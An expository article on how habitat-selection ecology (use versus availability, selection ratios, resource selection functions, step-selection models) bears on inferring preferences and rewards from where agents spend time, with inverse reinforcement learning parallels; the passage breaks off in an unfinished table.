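# What habitat selection ecology teaches about inferring preferences from where agents spend time

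## Use, availability, preference and reward defined

Habitat selection is the process by which an animal uses some kinds of places more or less than their share of the places available to it would predict. Ecologists mostly study it by tracking animals with radio or GPS transmitters and comparing their recorded positions with a sample of positions they could have occupied. They call this a use-availability design. Machine learning has a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where researchers observe an agent's behaviour and try to infer its reward function, the numerical goal that would explain that behaviour. Researchers in both fields use a record of where an agent spent its time to infer what it wanted.

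Suppose a GPS collar records a deer's position every hour for a summer, and 80 percent of the positions fall in meadow. This doesn't show that the deer likes meadow, because the valley it lives in is also 80 percent meadow, and a deer that moved without regard to vegetation would produce the same percentage.

### Rival explanations of time spent

Availability is the simplest rival to preference, and there are at least four others.

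The effort of travelling can keep an animal out of habitat it prefers. A deer might pick woodland if it could get there easily, but the woodland lies across a highway or an hour's walk away. *A plain language review and guidance for modeling animal habitat-selection* (Gerber, Setash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an animal of about 10 kilograms with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. It can cover at most 1,350 metres in the 15 minutes between two recorded positions, so anything further off was unavailable for that step. *Modelling habitat selection using tracking data from central place foraging species*, a guide to tracking data from animals that return to a nest or den, describes two errors that analysts make when they ignore these limits on movement. Distant habitat looks avoided because the animal could not reach it, and habitat near the animal's track looks selected because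 it was always close by.

The deer may also just be crossing the meadow on its way to water, and position data alone rarely show whether it is. Northrup, Vander Wal and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat‐selection modeling*, assume for simplicity that an animal present at a place is using it in some way. They warn that this treats foraging, resting and hiding from predators alike. The glossary in *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* gives both a loose definition of use, presence in a habitat, and a stricter one, exploiting the habitat to meet a biological need. A deer that is only crossing the meadow arguably meets just the loose definition.

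Competition can also affect where a deer spends its time. Deer already in the woodland may drive newcomers out or eat enough of the food that newcomers do better elsewhere. A latecomer's location record then reflects what earlier arrivals left available.

The last possibility is that the record is wrong. A collar records a position only when it gets a satellite fix, and dense canopy can block the signal. If this collar misses half of its fixes under trees and none in the open, a deer that spends a third of its time in woodland will appear to spend only a fifth of it there, which matches the record of 80 percent meadow. The deer's actual use of woodland would then be well above woodland's 20 percent share of the valley.

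The 80 percent figure is consistent with all of these explanations, and more than one can be true at once. For example, the deer could prefer woodland, lose most of it to other deer, and also have a faulty tracking collar.

### The ecologists' terms

Use, or occupancy, is the share of an agent's time, or of its recorded locations, that falls in a given kind of place. The kind of place is a habitat, which Northrup and colleagues define as a point in environmental space, that is, a particular combination of conditions, resources and risks, such as a given elevation, vegetation and distance from a road. By this definition, two hillsides many kilometres apart are the same habitat if their conditions, resources and risks match.

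Availability is the distribution of places the agent could have used. The analyst chooses this distribution rather than observing it directly, perhaps by drawing a boundary around the home range and treating every point inside as equally open to the animal. Every result of the analysis depends on that choice. Accessibility is how easily the agent can reach a place from where it is, given distance, barriers and the effort of travel. Many ecologists include accessibility in availability. The 2021 review, for example, defines the available distribution as covering only places the animal can reach. Separating the two terms is useful because a habitat can cover half the map and still be hard to reach.

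Selection is use out of proportion to availability. A deer with 80 percent of its positions in meadow, in a valley that is 80 percent meadow, shows no selection. If the valley were 40 percent meadow, the same positions would mean the deer used meadow at twice its share of the valley. A selection coefficient measures this disproportion for a stated definition of availability.

Preference is what the agent would choose if all options were equally available. Johnson gave the word this sense in a 1980 paper that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, and Northrup and colleagues keep it in their glossary. Others use the word more loosely. The guide to central place foragers describes the output of an ordinary selection model as "relative preference", although nobody has equalised availability in the underlying data. The glossary in *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize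 species-habitat associations* uses preference to define selection, as the process whereby individuals "preferentially use, or occupy" habitats. A reader who sees "elk prefer meadow" therefore has to check whether it reports a selection coefficient or claims that elk would choose meadow if all options were equally available.

How much an animal uses a habitat relative to its availability can be a very misleading measure of preference. Suppose an animal needs one hour a day at the waterside, about 4 percent of its time, whatever the landscape. Where waterside makes up 1 percent of the land, the animal uses it at four times its share and seems strongly attracted to it. Where waterside makes up half the land, the animal uses it at a twelfth of its share and seems to avoid it, even though its need for water is the same. Ecologists call a change in selection with availability a functional response.

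The example also shows that preference in Johnson's sense can differ from value, which is what a place is worth to an agent. Offered equal areas of waterside and dry ground, this animal would spend 96 percent of its time on dry ground, but it would die without the water. In ecology, value means fitness, the contribution to survival and reproduction. *The ecology behind species-habitat-association models*, a textbook chapter, makes this precise as the rate at which a population would grow if it lived in an environment made up entirely of one habitat.

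The same chapter explains when the number of animals in a habitat would accurately reflect its value. Let *F₀* be the growth rate per head in an empty habitat, and let each added animal lower that rate by a fixed amount *b*, so the rate with *N* animals is *F₀* − *bN*. Numbers stop changing when the rate reaches zero, at *N* = *F₀*/*b*. If *b* is 0.01, a habitat with *F₀* of 0.2 ends up with 20 animals and one with 0.4 ends up with 40, so density is proportional to value. For animals that move about, this result depends on the assumptions behind the "ideal free distribution" of Fretwell and Lucas (1969), which are that every animal knows the current worth of every patch and can enter any of them instantly and on equal terms with the residents. The population must also have filled the landscape to capacity. These assumptions are demanding, and they fail when moving takes time or energy or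 when neighbours are territorial. Even when they all hold, every habitat where the population would shrink ends up with zero animals, so density cannot rank the bad habitats.

### Johnson's four scales

Johnson's paper also separated four scales, or "orders", at which an animal can be selective. The first is the range of a whole species. Gray whales live in the Pacific but are virtually absent from the North Atlantic, where they died out in the early eighteenth century, at least partly because of whaling. The Atlantic probably still suits them, as the textbook chapter notes, so even at this scale absence can reflect history more than habitat quality.

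Second-order selection concerns where an individual places its home range within the species' range, such as a deer settling in one valley and not the next. Third-order selection concerns which patches an animal uses within its home range. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, researchers compare mallard nest sites with other points in an area the size of a breeding mallard's home range. Fourth-order selection is the choice of items within a patch, such as which plants the deer eats there.

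Whether an animal has selected a habitat can depend on the scale, even when the data come from the same collar. Say the wider region is 30 percent meadow, the deer's home range is 80 percent meadow, and 80 percent of its recorded positions are in meadow. The deer has selected meadow strongly at the second order, since its home range contains nearly three times the regional share, but not at all at the third order, since it uses meadow in proportion to what its home range contains.

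Some studies fall between Johnson's orders. Gerber and colleagues describe one that compares the GPS positions of mule deer with points drawn from the whole national forest the deer inhabit. It sits between the second and third orders because the used points come from inside the home ranges and most of the available points come from outside them. Johnson had allowed that the orders could be divided more finely.

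### The same problem on a grid

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act in ways that collect reward. A three-by-three grid map is enough to illustrate its basic terms. An agent starts each round at a den in the southwest corner, and berries grow in the northeast corner. A river fills the middle column, and the agent can cross it only at a ford in the central square.

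Each square the agent can stand on is a state. The actions are the moves north, south, east and west. The transition dynamics determine what happens after each action. On dry land, a move always succeeds. At the ford, the current is strong, and a move fails half the time, leaving the agent where it was. After one step at the berries, the round ends and the agent is back at the den. The reward function assigns 1 to the berries and 0 to every other square.

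A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy from the den is to go north, east through the ford, east again and then north. Visitation frequency is how often the agent is in each state under that policy. The agent needs two steps on average to get out of the ford and one step everywhere else, so a round averages six steps, two of them in the ford.

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from that state onward. The values below include only rewards from the current round, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth.

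| Square | Reward | Value | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Den (southwest) | 0 | 0.60 | 1/6 |
| West bank | 0 | 0.66 | 1/6 |
| Ford | 0 | 0.74 | 1/3 |
| East bank | 0 | 0.90 | 1/6 |
| Berries (northeast) | 1 | 1.00 | 1/6 |
| Northwest corner | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Southeast corner | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

The agent spends twice as long at the ford as at the berries, though the ford itself gives no reward. An observer who measured reward by time spent would wrongly conclude that the ford is more rewarding than the berries. The southeast corner is only two steps from the berries, so it has a higher value than the ford, but the agent never goes there because no good route from the den passes through it.

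Dividing use by availability does not correct the observer's inference if availability is defined carelessly. If the observer treats all seven squares as equally available, use of the ford is 2.3 times its share of availability, and use of the berries is 1.2 times theirs. This calculation leaves out the dynamics. An observer who knows about the current can see that it would keep any agent trying to cross in the ford for a long time. IRL methods, including the widely used maximum entropy version, account for the dynamics for this reason.

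Habitat therefore corresponds to state, use to visitation frequency, and availability to what the dynamics allow the agent to reach. The parallel is closest when ecologists redefine availability at every step as the places the animal could have reached from its last position, and looser when they treat availability as one fixed area on a map.

The grid differs from a real habitat in two ways. Its rules are known exactly, whereas an ecologist has to guess which places a deer could have reached, or even which ones it knew about. The grid also has only one agent, so the berries are worth the same however many rounds it plays, while a meadow loses value as it fills with deer. A selection coefficient is also different from a reward. It describes how use departs from availability, and an agent may use a place heavily only because of where it leads.

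### What kinds of evidence can test

Researchers can use theory to work out what pattern of occupancy a given preference would produce, depending on how difficult movement is, and so whether two different preferences could produce the same record. In a simulation, they set the preference of an artificial animal or agent themselves, so they can also check whether a method recovers it from the tracks, though neither theory nor simulation can establish what any real animal wants.

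Controlled choice experiments come closest to measuring preference in Johnson's sense. An experimenter can give a captive animal, or an AI agent built on a language model, equal access to every option, then make one option harder to get and see whether the choice holds. But the setting is artificial and the options are few. Tracking animals in the wild captures their behaviour in a real setting, but researchers can't equalise the options there, so tracking measures selection under an assumed availability. Records of survival and breeding provide evidence about value because they can show whether animals do well in the places where they crowd.

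Researchers can also use recorded trajectories of animals and people to test whether a reward function inferred from one set of journeys predicts behaviour in a new place or after a road closes. A good prediction there is stronger evidence for the reward function than a close fit to the original tracks, since many reward functions may fit those tracks equally well. Operators of online platforms have an advantage over field ecologists because they can record which items they showed each user. Ecologists would call this availability, while platforms call it exposure. If the operator also randomises what it shows, researchers can separate users' choices from the platform's selection of items, but the time a user spends on an item still does not reveal whether the user was glad of it.

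## How ecologists estimate selection from used and available places

The simplest way to estimate selection needs only division. More elaborate methods can handle continuous features such as elevation, but with only two habitats they all use the same arithmetic. *The interpretation of habitat preference metrics under use–availability designs* (Beyer, Haydon and colleagues, 2010) gives an example small enough to work through by hand with each method: 50 recorded locations of one animal, 36 in meadow and 14 in forest.

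### The selection ratio

A selection ratio is a habitat's share of use divided by its share of availability. Suppose the land open to the animal is half meadow and half forest, and 72 percent of the animal's locations are in meadow. The ratio is 0.72/0.50, or 1.44, for meadow and 0.28/0.50, or 0.56, for forest. A ratio of 1 means the animal used the habitat in proportion to its area. R Documentation's *wi {adehabitatHS}*, the help page for a statistical software package, lists this ratio as the Manly selectivity measure, after the statistician Bryan Manly.

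Single ratios can mislead because shares of use have to add up to one. Suppose an animal's range is one-fifth marsh, two-fifths meadow and two-fifths forest, and the animal never enters the marsh but wanders at random through the rest. It spends half its time in meadow and half in forest, so both have a ratio of 1.25 and look preferred, although the animal is indifferent between them. Aebischer and colleagues warned in 1993 that avoiding one habitat type will almost always make others appear preferred.

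Dividing one habitat's ratio by another's avoids this problem. For the marsh-avoiding animal, 1.25/1.25 is 1, which correctly indicates no selection between meadow and forest. For the animal with 50 locations, 1.44/0.56 is 2.57, so it used a hectare of meadow 2.57 times as much as a hectare of forest.

The ratios do not reliably forecast what an animal would do if all habitats were equally available, which would be its preference in the strict sense, because they can change when availability changes. They do change for the animal that needs one hour a day at the waterside. Where waterside is scarce, its ratios are about 4.2 for waterside and 0.97 for dry ground. A forecast based on those ratios would be that, with equal areas of each, it spends 81 percent of its time at the waterside, when it actually spends 4 percent.

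### The selection function

Ratios work for categories such as meadow and forest, but elevation or distance from a road would have to be cut into bands first. Ecologists avoid this with a weighted distribution. Let *x* stand for the features of a place, *f*_available(*x*) for how common those features are on the available land, and *f*_used(*x*) for how common they are among the places the animal used. Then

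*f*_used(*x*) = *w*(*x*) *f*_available(*x*) / ∫ *w*(*x*) *f*_available(*x*) d*x*

The resource selection function, *w*(*x*), gives more weight to habitats the animal selects and less to those it avoids. The integral in the denominator is the average weight over all available land, and dividing by it makes the used shares add up to one.

Lele and Keim (2006), in *Weighted Distributions and Estimation of Resource Selection Probability Functions*, compare the animal to someone conducting a survey, who draws units from a population and reports each with a probability that depends on its characteristics. The ecologist has a map of the population, which is the available land, and wants to learn the reporting probabilities, whereas a survey statistician knows those probabilities and wants to learn about the population.

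Ecologists usually give the function an exponential form, *w*(*x*) = exp(*b*·*x*), where *b*·*x* is short for *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ and so on, with one coefficient for each feature. An exponential is never negative, and its coefficients are simple to interpret because raising a feature by one unit multiplies the relative use of a place by exp(*b*). With a single feature that equals 1 in meadow and 0 in forest, exp(*b*) is the 2.57 from the previous calculation and *b* is its natural logarithm, 0.94. A positive *b* indicates selection for meadow over forest, a negative *b* indicates the opposite, and zero indicates no selection.

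Multiplying *w* by any constant leaves the used distribution unchanged, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. An animal that accepts 50 percent of the meadow plots it meets and 20 percent of the forest plots therefore produces the same pattern of use as one that accepts 5 percent and 2 percent.

Many reward-inference methods use almost the same formula. They assume an agent picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of what the option is worth to it, a rule known as softmax. If each available point on the map is an option worth *b*·*x*, softmax gives exactly the weighted distribution. Adding the same amount to the worth of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, just as the constant cancels in the weighted distribution.

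### Fitting it by logistic regression

In practice, analysts have a map of availability but no formula for it, so they have to approximate the integral. They usually draw a large number of random points from the available land, label them 0, label the animal's recorded locations 1, and run a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a 1 depend on the features. Nobody has checked whether the animal visited the random points, so the regression does not compare visited places with unvisited ones.

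The procedure works for a different reason. Suppose there are *n*₁ recorded locations and *n*₀ random points. Among all the points with features *x*, the odds of picking a recorded location are *n*₁*f*_used(*x*) to *n*₀*f*_available(*x*). Replacing *f*_used with the weighted distribution makes *f*_available cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

log odds = log(*n*₁/*n*₀) − log *W* + *b*·*x*

where *W* is the average weight over the available land. This is a logistic regression whose slopes are the selection coefficients. Everything else ends up in the intercept.

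In the example, 1,000 random points would put about 500 in meadow and 500 in forest. The odds are 36 to 500 in meadow and 14 to 500 in forest, so the slope is log(36/14), or 0.94, and the intercept is log(14/500), or −3.58. With 10,000 random points and the same animal locations, the slope is still 0.94, but the intercept falls to −5.88. The intercept depends on how many random points the analyst drew and how often the collar was set to record, neither of which has any biological meaning.

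The regression's fitted probabilities are just as uninformative. With 1,000 random points, the fitted probability for meadow is 36/536, or 6.7 percent, which is the chance that a meadow row in the data table came from the collar. Northrup and colleagues warn that the standard prediction command in R can lead analysts to use these probabilities by mistake. To map selection, analysts should drop the intercept and calculate exp(*b*·*x*).

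### Why a Poisson process gives the same estimates

The inhomogeneous Poisson point process is a more natural model for a scatter of points on a map. Its intensity at each place is the expected number of points per unit area. The count in any region is random, with a mean equal to the intensity summed over that region, and counts in regions that don't overlap are independent. Ecologists usually set the intensity to exp(*a* + *b*·*x*), where *a* is an intercept.

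Such a process can be simulated by drawing the total number of points and then scattering that many points independently, with a density proportional to exp(*b*·*x*). The intercept affects only the number of points. The density is the weighted distribution again, with every hectare of the study area equally available, so fitting either model to the same locations gives the same *b*.

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, give two conditions for the best-fitting values. The intercept makes the expected number of points equal the number recorded. The slopes make the average features of the fitted density equal the average features of the recorded locations. In the example, the second condition requires the model to put 72 percent of points in meadow. When half the land is meadow, that share is exp(*b*)/(exp(*b*) + 1), so *b*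 is again 0.94.

Fithian and Hastie also show that Maxent (short for maximum entropy), a popular program for mapping where species live, gives identical slopes. Maximum entropy IRL uses a similar condition, in which the rewards must make the expected features of an agent's journeys match those of the recorded journeys.

The Poisson model also settled how many random points to draw. Ecologists used to call these points "pseudo-absences" and chose their number by rules of thumb, often as some multiple of the number of recorded locations. Warton and Shepherd (2010), in *Poisson point process models solve the "pseudo-absence problem" for presence-only data*, proved that as the number of random points grows, the slopes from logistic regression converge on those of the Poisson model, while the intercept goes to minus infinity. The random points therefore serve to approximate an integral, and the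 analyst should keep adding them until the result stops changing. For 721 records of a tree species near Sydney, in a region of 86,000 square kilometres, Warton and Shepherd needed about 86,000 points on a regular grid, or roughly one per square kilometre.

Using too few random points can bias the estimated slopes as well as make them noisy. The true selection function is almost never exactly exponential, and when it isn't, logistic regression can give different slopes from the Poisson model. Fithian and Hastie found that this bias lasts until the random points vastly outnumber the recorded locations. They correct it by giving each random point a very large weight in the regression, which reproduces exactly the slopes the Poisson model would give with the same random points. The two-habitat example doesn't have this problem because a single slope can fit any pair of ratios perfectly.

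However, fitting a Poisson model cannot correct for biased records, because the model describes the recorded points rather than the animals themselves. Fithian and Hastie reproduce a map of koala sightings that cluster near roads and cities, and remark that the clustering probably reflects the behaviour of people more than that of koalas. GPS collars don't rely on people seeing the animal, but successive fixes come from one continuous track, which violates the Poisson model's assumption that points are independent. Ignoring this usually makes the coefficients look more precise than they are.

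### Available points that the animal used

Some of the random points inevitably fall in places the animal used. Keating and Cherry argued in *Use and Interpretation of Logistic Regression in Habitat-Selection Studies* (2004) that this contamination undermines most uses of logistic regression on use-availability data. Their example was a dragon from the Harry Potter novels that hides its nests in old-growth trees. Researchers can find some nest trees by radio-tracking females, and can measure availability by sampling the forest's trees at random, but they can't tell which of the random trees also hold nests.

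In medical research this would be a serious flaw, because a study that compares patients with healthy controls gives biased results if some of the controls have the disease undetected. By analogy, Keating and Cherry advised ecologists to use the results of use-availability regressions only to rank habitats, unless use was rare. If use was rare on average, they said, ecologists could compare odds, but could interpret the results as relative probabilities only after showing that use was rare in every habitat.

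Whether contamination of the available sample by used plots does any harm depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. If an animal uses 500 of 1,000 meadow plots and 100 of 1,000 forest plots, a meadow plot is five times as likely to be used. Comparing used plots with all available plots gives (500/100)/(1,000/1,000), which is 5. Comparing used plots with unused plots gives (500/100)/(500/900), which is 9. This is the odds ratio, and it exaggerates the difference in probability. An analyst who wants relative probability should therefore leave the used plots in the available sample, which is meant to represent all of the land.

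Johnson, Nielsen and colleagues made this case in 2006, in *Resource selection functions based on use-availability data*. (This is not the Johnson who wrote the 1980 paper on the four scales.) They treated the problem as one of weighted distributions and showed that logistic regression can recover every coefficient of an exponential selection function except the intercept. Lele and Keim agreed that contamination becomes "irrelevant" from this perspective, and Northrup and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in their review.

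One of Keating and Cherry's own simulations supports the reply. They created a population with extreme contamination, in which half of all sites were used, and gave it a true selection function that was exponential with a coefficient of −1. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, logistic regression gave an average estimate of −1.005. They objected that some fitted probabilities exceeded 1 in 505 of the data sets. That is a good reason not to interpret an exponential function as an absolute probability, but it isn't evidence that contamination biases the coefficients.

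In another, more worrying simulation, Keating and Cherry made the true probability of use follow an S-shaped curve with elevation, on a map of about 2,500 square kilometres of the upper Yellowstone River valley in Montana. They approximated the curve with exponential functions of up to five powers of elevation and used a standard statistical criterion to choose among them. Three quarters of the chosen models implied some probabilities above 1, and one reached 5.71. Places with very different probabilities of use often received nearly the same score, so even the ranking was unreliable. Much of this error probably came from fitting the wrong shape of curve, which can happen with or without contamination.

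#### Can the same data give absolute probabilities?

If an animal is five times as likely to use meadow as forest, that ratio alone doesn't show whether the probabilities are 50 and 10 percent or 0.5 and 0.1 percent. The difference might matter a lot to a wildlife manager, because in a badly damaged landscape, even the best remaining habitat could be one the animal hardly ever accepts.

Lele and Keim argued that use-availability data can give absolute probabilities if the selection function is not exponential. An exponential curve multiplied by a constant is still exponential, so the data can't distinguish the two. An S-shaped logistic curve has to flatten as it approaches 1, and the amount of flattening indicates how close to 1 it is. The method can't work if every feature is a category, such as meadow or forest, because then there is no curve to examine. This helps explain why a similar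 logistic method that Keating and Cherry tried in the 2004 paper did not give a unique answer with categorical features.

The method worked in simulation but needed a lot of data. Lele and Keim generated sites from a known logistic curve and compared their estimates with those from an ordinary regression that also included the unused sites. With 500 sites, estimates of the intercept, which sets the absolute level, had a standard deviation of 1.29 under their method and 0.23 under ordinary regression. With 2,000 sites, the figures were 0.45 and 0.11. They then applied the method to 6,337 winter locations from ten mountain goats in British Columbia. The goats selected warm slopes close to steep terrain where they could escape predators, and the logistic curve fitted better than the exponential one.

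Lele (2009), in *A New Method for Estimation of Resource Selection Probability Function*, described the original fitting procedure as valid but numerically unstable and offered a steadier one. The steadier procedure does not answer the main objection, raised later by Hastie and Fithian, that the absolute level is identifiable only if the assumed curve is exactly right. This objection persuaded Northrup and colleagues to leave these methods out of their guidance. If animals' response to elevation follows a slightly different curve, the method will treat the difference in shape as information about the level. The simulation couldn't expose this weakness because Lele and Keim generated its data from the same type of curve they fitted. The better fit to the goat data doesn't remove it either, since a curve can fit better than an exponential and still be wrong. For most tracking data, analysts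 can estimate only relative selection with any confidence.

An absolute probability of use is also difficult to define because it depends on the area and time over which use is measured. Fithian and Hastie point out that the probability of finding at least one bird is higher in a two-kilometre square than in a one-kilometre square, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the size of the square. Lele and Keim acknowledge that an animal tracked for long enough will visit most of its study area, and the probability of use would then approach 1 for every habitat.

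### Whose use and whose availability

Ecologists distinguish four study designs, according to whether they measure use and availability for the population, for each animal or for each location.

| Design | Use | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| I | Whole population, individuals not identified | Whole population |
| II | Each animal | Whole population |
| III | Each animal | Each animal |
| IV | Each location | Each location |

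An aerial count of elk in different kinds of vegetation is design I, because the observers can't tell one elk from another. Radio collars make the other designs possible. Design II compares the places each collared animal uses with those available across a shared study area, and design III compares them with those available in the animal's own home range. In design IV, every recorded location has its own set of alternatives, such as all the land the animal could have reached since its previous recorded location. Step-selection functions, which compare each movement with others the animal could have made from the same point, belong to this design.

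The choice of design can change the result. Suppose two deer live in a region that is half meadow. The first deer's home range is 80 percent meadow, and 80 percent of its locations are in meadow. For the second deer, both figures are 20 percent. Design I pools the locations, so if each deer contributes the same number, use and availability are both 50 percent and the selection ratio is 1. Design II compares each deer's use with availability across the region. The ratios are 1.6 for the first deer and 0.4 for the second, so the first seems to select meadow and the second to avoid it. Design III compares each deer's use with availability in its own home range, so both ratios are 1.

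Designs II and III both give correct results for these deer, because they measure selection at different scales, as Johnson's orders do. Design I hides the difference between the animals, and its result also depends on how many locations each collar records. If the first deer's collar recorded four times as many locations as the second's, pooled use of meadow would rise to 68 percent and the ratio to 1.36, although neither deer had changed its behaviour.

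### When the coefficient changes sign

Even after choosing a design, the analyst has to decide where the available land ends. Beyer and colleagues used their 50 locations to show how much can depend on this. Let *r* be the share of the available land that is meadow. With 36 locations in meadow and 14 in forest, the selection coefficient for meadow is

*b* = log[((1 − *r*)/*r*) × (36/14)]

The locations stay fixed while *r* varies.

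| Meadow as a share of available land (*r*) | Coefficient (*b*) | Apparent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.33 | Strong selection for meadow |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | Selection for meadow |
| 0.72 | 0 | No selection |
| 0.90 | −1.25 | Avoidance of meadow |

An analyst could get any of these values by drawing a different boundary. A boundary around the whole district might include a lot of forest and give an *r* of 0.2, while a tight one around the animal's favourite valley might give 0.9. The animal would seem to prefer meadow in the first analysis and avoid it in the second.

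Standard statistical tests would not detect the problem. If the 50 locations are independent and *r* is treated as known, the standard error of *b* is about 0.31 in every row. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.9 when *r* is 0.2, and from about −1.9 to −0.6 when *r* is 0.9. Both results are statistically significant but have opposite signs. Collecting more locations would narrow both intervals without bringing them closer together.

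The formula is the sum of log(36/14), which comes from the animal, and log((1 − *r*)/*r*), which comes from the analyst's map, so an error in the map directly changes the coefficient. The same happens when an observer infers rewards with the softmax rule but assumes the wrong choice set. If an agent had equal numbers of meadow and forest options, but the observer assumes nine meadow options for every forest one, the inferred reward for meadow is too low by log 9, or about 2.2.

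Each of the four coefficients correctly describes how the animal's use differed from a particular baseline, but people often omit the baseline when they repeat the result.

Beyer and colleagues identify three limits on what a selection coefficient can show. First, it does not reveal an animal's underlying motivation, because it depends as much on the availability sample as on the animal's behaviour. Second, coefficients from studies with different availability are not directly comparable. A coefficient of 2.33 in one valley and 0.94 in another might come from animals that divide their time identically. Third, a coefficient may not match a habitat's value to the animal. For example, an animal may seem to avoid the waterside even though it needs it.

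They nevertheless maintain that selection models can predict where animals will be. In the example, when *r* is 0.2, exp(*b*) is 10.3, and weighting the available meadow by that amount gives a predicted meadow share of (0.2 × 10.3)/(0.2 × 10.3 + 0.8), or 72 percent. When *r* is 0.9, exp(*b*) is 0.29, and the prediction is (0.9 × 0.29)/(0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1), which is also 72 percent. The coefficient compensates for the analyst's choice of boundary, as long as the prediction uses the same boundary.

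The compensation fails when the analyst applies the coefficient to a different landscape. In a new valley that is half meadow, the coefficient of 2.33 predicts that the animal will spend 91 percent of its time in meadow, and the coefficient of −1.25 predicts 22 percent. Both models fit the original 50 locations equally well, so the analyst can't use those locations to choose between the predictions.

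## What theory says about time spent when movement is costly

Ecologists can define the available land separately for each recorded position, as in design IV, instead of drawing a single boundary around it. The land that counts as available then depends on where the animal is and how it moves.

### Selection one step at a time

A step is the straight line between two successive recorded positions. A step-selection function treats the end of each step as a choice among the places within reach. The chance that an animal at *x* goes next to *y* is

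*p*(*y*|*x*) = *k*(*y*|*x*) *w*(*y*) / *Z*(*x*)

The movement kernel, *k*(*y*|*x*), is what the chance of that step would be if habitat made no difference, so it reflects the animal's speed and how far away *y* is. The selection weight, *w*(*y*), is usually exp(*b*·*x*) again, calculated from the endpoint's features. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of *k*(*y*|*x*) *w*(*y*) over every reachable *y*, and dividing by it makes the chances add up to one. Linearly solvable decision processes, a class of models in reinforcement learning, have the same form, with the exponential of a state's value in place of *w*.

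Suppose a deer gives meadow a weight of 2 and forest 1. At a spot where the kernel puts 80 percent of the deer's possible steps in forest, *Z* is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.2, and the deer ends its next step in meadow with probability 0.4/1.2, or 33 percent. At a spot where the kernel puts 80 percent of the steps in meadow, that probability is 1.6/1.8, or 89 percent, even though the deer's selection is the same in both places.

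Fortin, Beyer and colleagues (2005) introduced the method in *Wolves influence elk movements*, a study of 13 female elk wintering in Yellowstone National Park. GPS collars recorded each elk's location every five hours, which gave 7,600 steps. The researchers matched each step with 200 random steps from the same starting point. They needed that many because aspen, the habitat they cared most about, covered less than 1 percent of the landscape. They took the lengths and turning angles of the random steps from the other collared elk, so that an animal's own habitat choices would not define what was available to it. A conditional logistic regression then compared each real step only with its own 200 alternatives.

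Where wolves were absent, an elk was about 1.4 times as likely to end a step in aspen as in open ground, other things being equal, and 0.75 times as likely to end it in conifer forest. The order changed as wolf activity rose. Where the wolf index was 1, on a scale that reached 1.4, an elk was, according to the fitted model, 0.58 times as likely to end a step in aspen as in open ground, and 1.02 times as likely to end it in conifer forest. Elk kept travelling through areas with high wolf activity but stopped favouring aspen there.

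In the elk model, a steep slope along a step also multiplied the odds that an elk would take it by 0.11. Even with no wolves about, an aspen stand beyond such a slope was therefore only 0.16 times as attractive a destination as open ground that the elk could reach without crossing one. An analysis that treated the whole winter range as equally available could make this look like weak selection of aspen. Fortin and colleagues also used snow and terrain to estimate the energy each step required, but found no significant effect on which steps the elk took.

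### Estimating movement and selection together

Fortin and colleagues took the lengths of their random steps from real elk in real habitat. This is a problem because animals tend to linger in places they like, which shortens their steps. So the observed lengths already contain some of the selection the analyst wants to measure.

*Integrated step selection analysis* (Avgar, Potts and colleagues, 2015) estimates the movement kernel and the selection weights in one regression. It assumes that, without habitat selection, step lengths would follow a standard distribution such as the gamma, whose density at length *l* is proportional to *l*^(*a*−1) exp(−*l*/*s*), where *a* is the shape and *s* the scale. The logarithm of this density is a weighted sum of *l* and log *l*, so an analyst can add *l* and log *l* to the regression like two more habitat features. Their coefficients then correct the initial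 guess at the kernel.

Suppose the observed steps fit a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 100 metres, with a mean of 200 metres. If the regression gives coefficients of 0.1 for log *l* and 0.002 for *l*, the corrected shape is 2.1 and the corrected scale is 1/(1/100 − 0.002), or 125 metres. In uniform country this animal would average about 260 metres a step, so habitat shortens its average step by about 60 metres.

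The correction is incomplete when the collar records positions less often than the animal makes decisions. In simulations, Avgar and colleagues found that the method still slightly underestimated how far animals would move without selection, because straight lines between recorded positions leave out detours. Estimates of the movement parameters could also be very imprecise, even with a large sample.

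### From single steps to long-run occupancy

A step-selection function describes where an animal is likely to move in the next few hours. Comparing it with a map of where the animal spends its year requires working out the pattern of use that those steps produce over the year.

Assume that the kernel is symmetric, meaning that, habitat aside, a step from *x* to *y* is as likely as a step from *y* to *x*. Let *u*(*x*) be the long-run share of time per unit area at *x*, and try the guess that *u*(*x*) is proportional to *w*(*x*) *Z*(*x*). The flow of steps from *x* to *y* is the time spent at *x* multiplied by the chance of moving to *y*:

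*u*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *w*(*x*) *Z*(*x*) × *k*(*y*|*x*) *w*(*y*) / *Z*(*x*) = *w*(*x*) *k*(*y*|*x*) *w*(*y*)

The flow from *y* to *x* is *w*(*y*) *k*(*x*|*y*) *w*(*x*), which equals the flow from *x* to *y* because the kernel is symmetric. The flows between every pair of places therefore cancel, so no place gains or loses time overall and the guess is a steady state. Mathematicians call this pairwise cancellation detailed balance. Barnett and Moorcroft (2007), in *Analytic steady-state space use patterns and rapid computations in mechanistic home range*, proved the result and noted that the steady state is unique under standard conditions, which hold as long as the animal's movement has some randomness.

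*Z*(*x*) is the average weight of the land within one step of *x*. If steps are long compared with the patches of habitat, the animal samples the same mixture from everywhere, so *Z* is constant and occupancy is proportional to *w*. If steps are short, nearly everything within reach of *x* resembles *x*, so *Z*(*x*) is close to *w*(*x*) and occupancy is proportional to *w* squared. If two habitats have weights of 1 and 2, the animal spends twice as much time per unit area in the second habitat when steps are long, and four times as much when steps are short.

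A landscape with two habitats shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose meadow has weight 2 and forest has weight 1, both cover equal areas, and a share *q* of possible steps end in the habitat where they began. The formula then gives a ratio of meadow time to forest time of 2(1 + *q*)/(2 − *q*).

| Share of possible steps that stay in the same habitat (*q*) | Meadow time to forest time | Share of time in meadow |
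|---|---|---|
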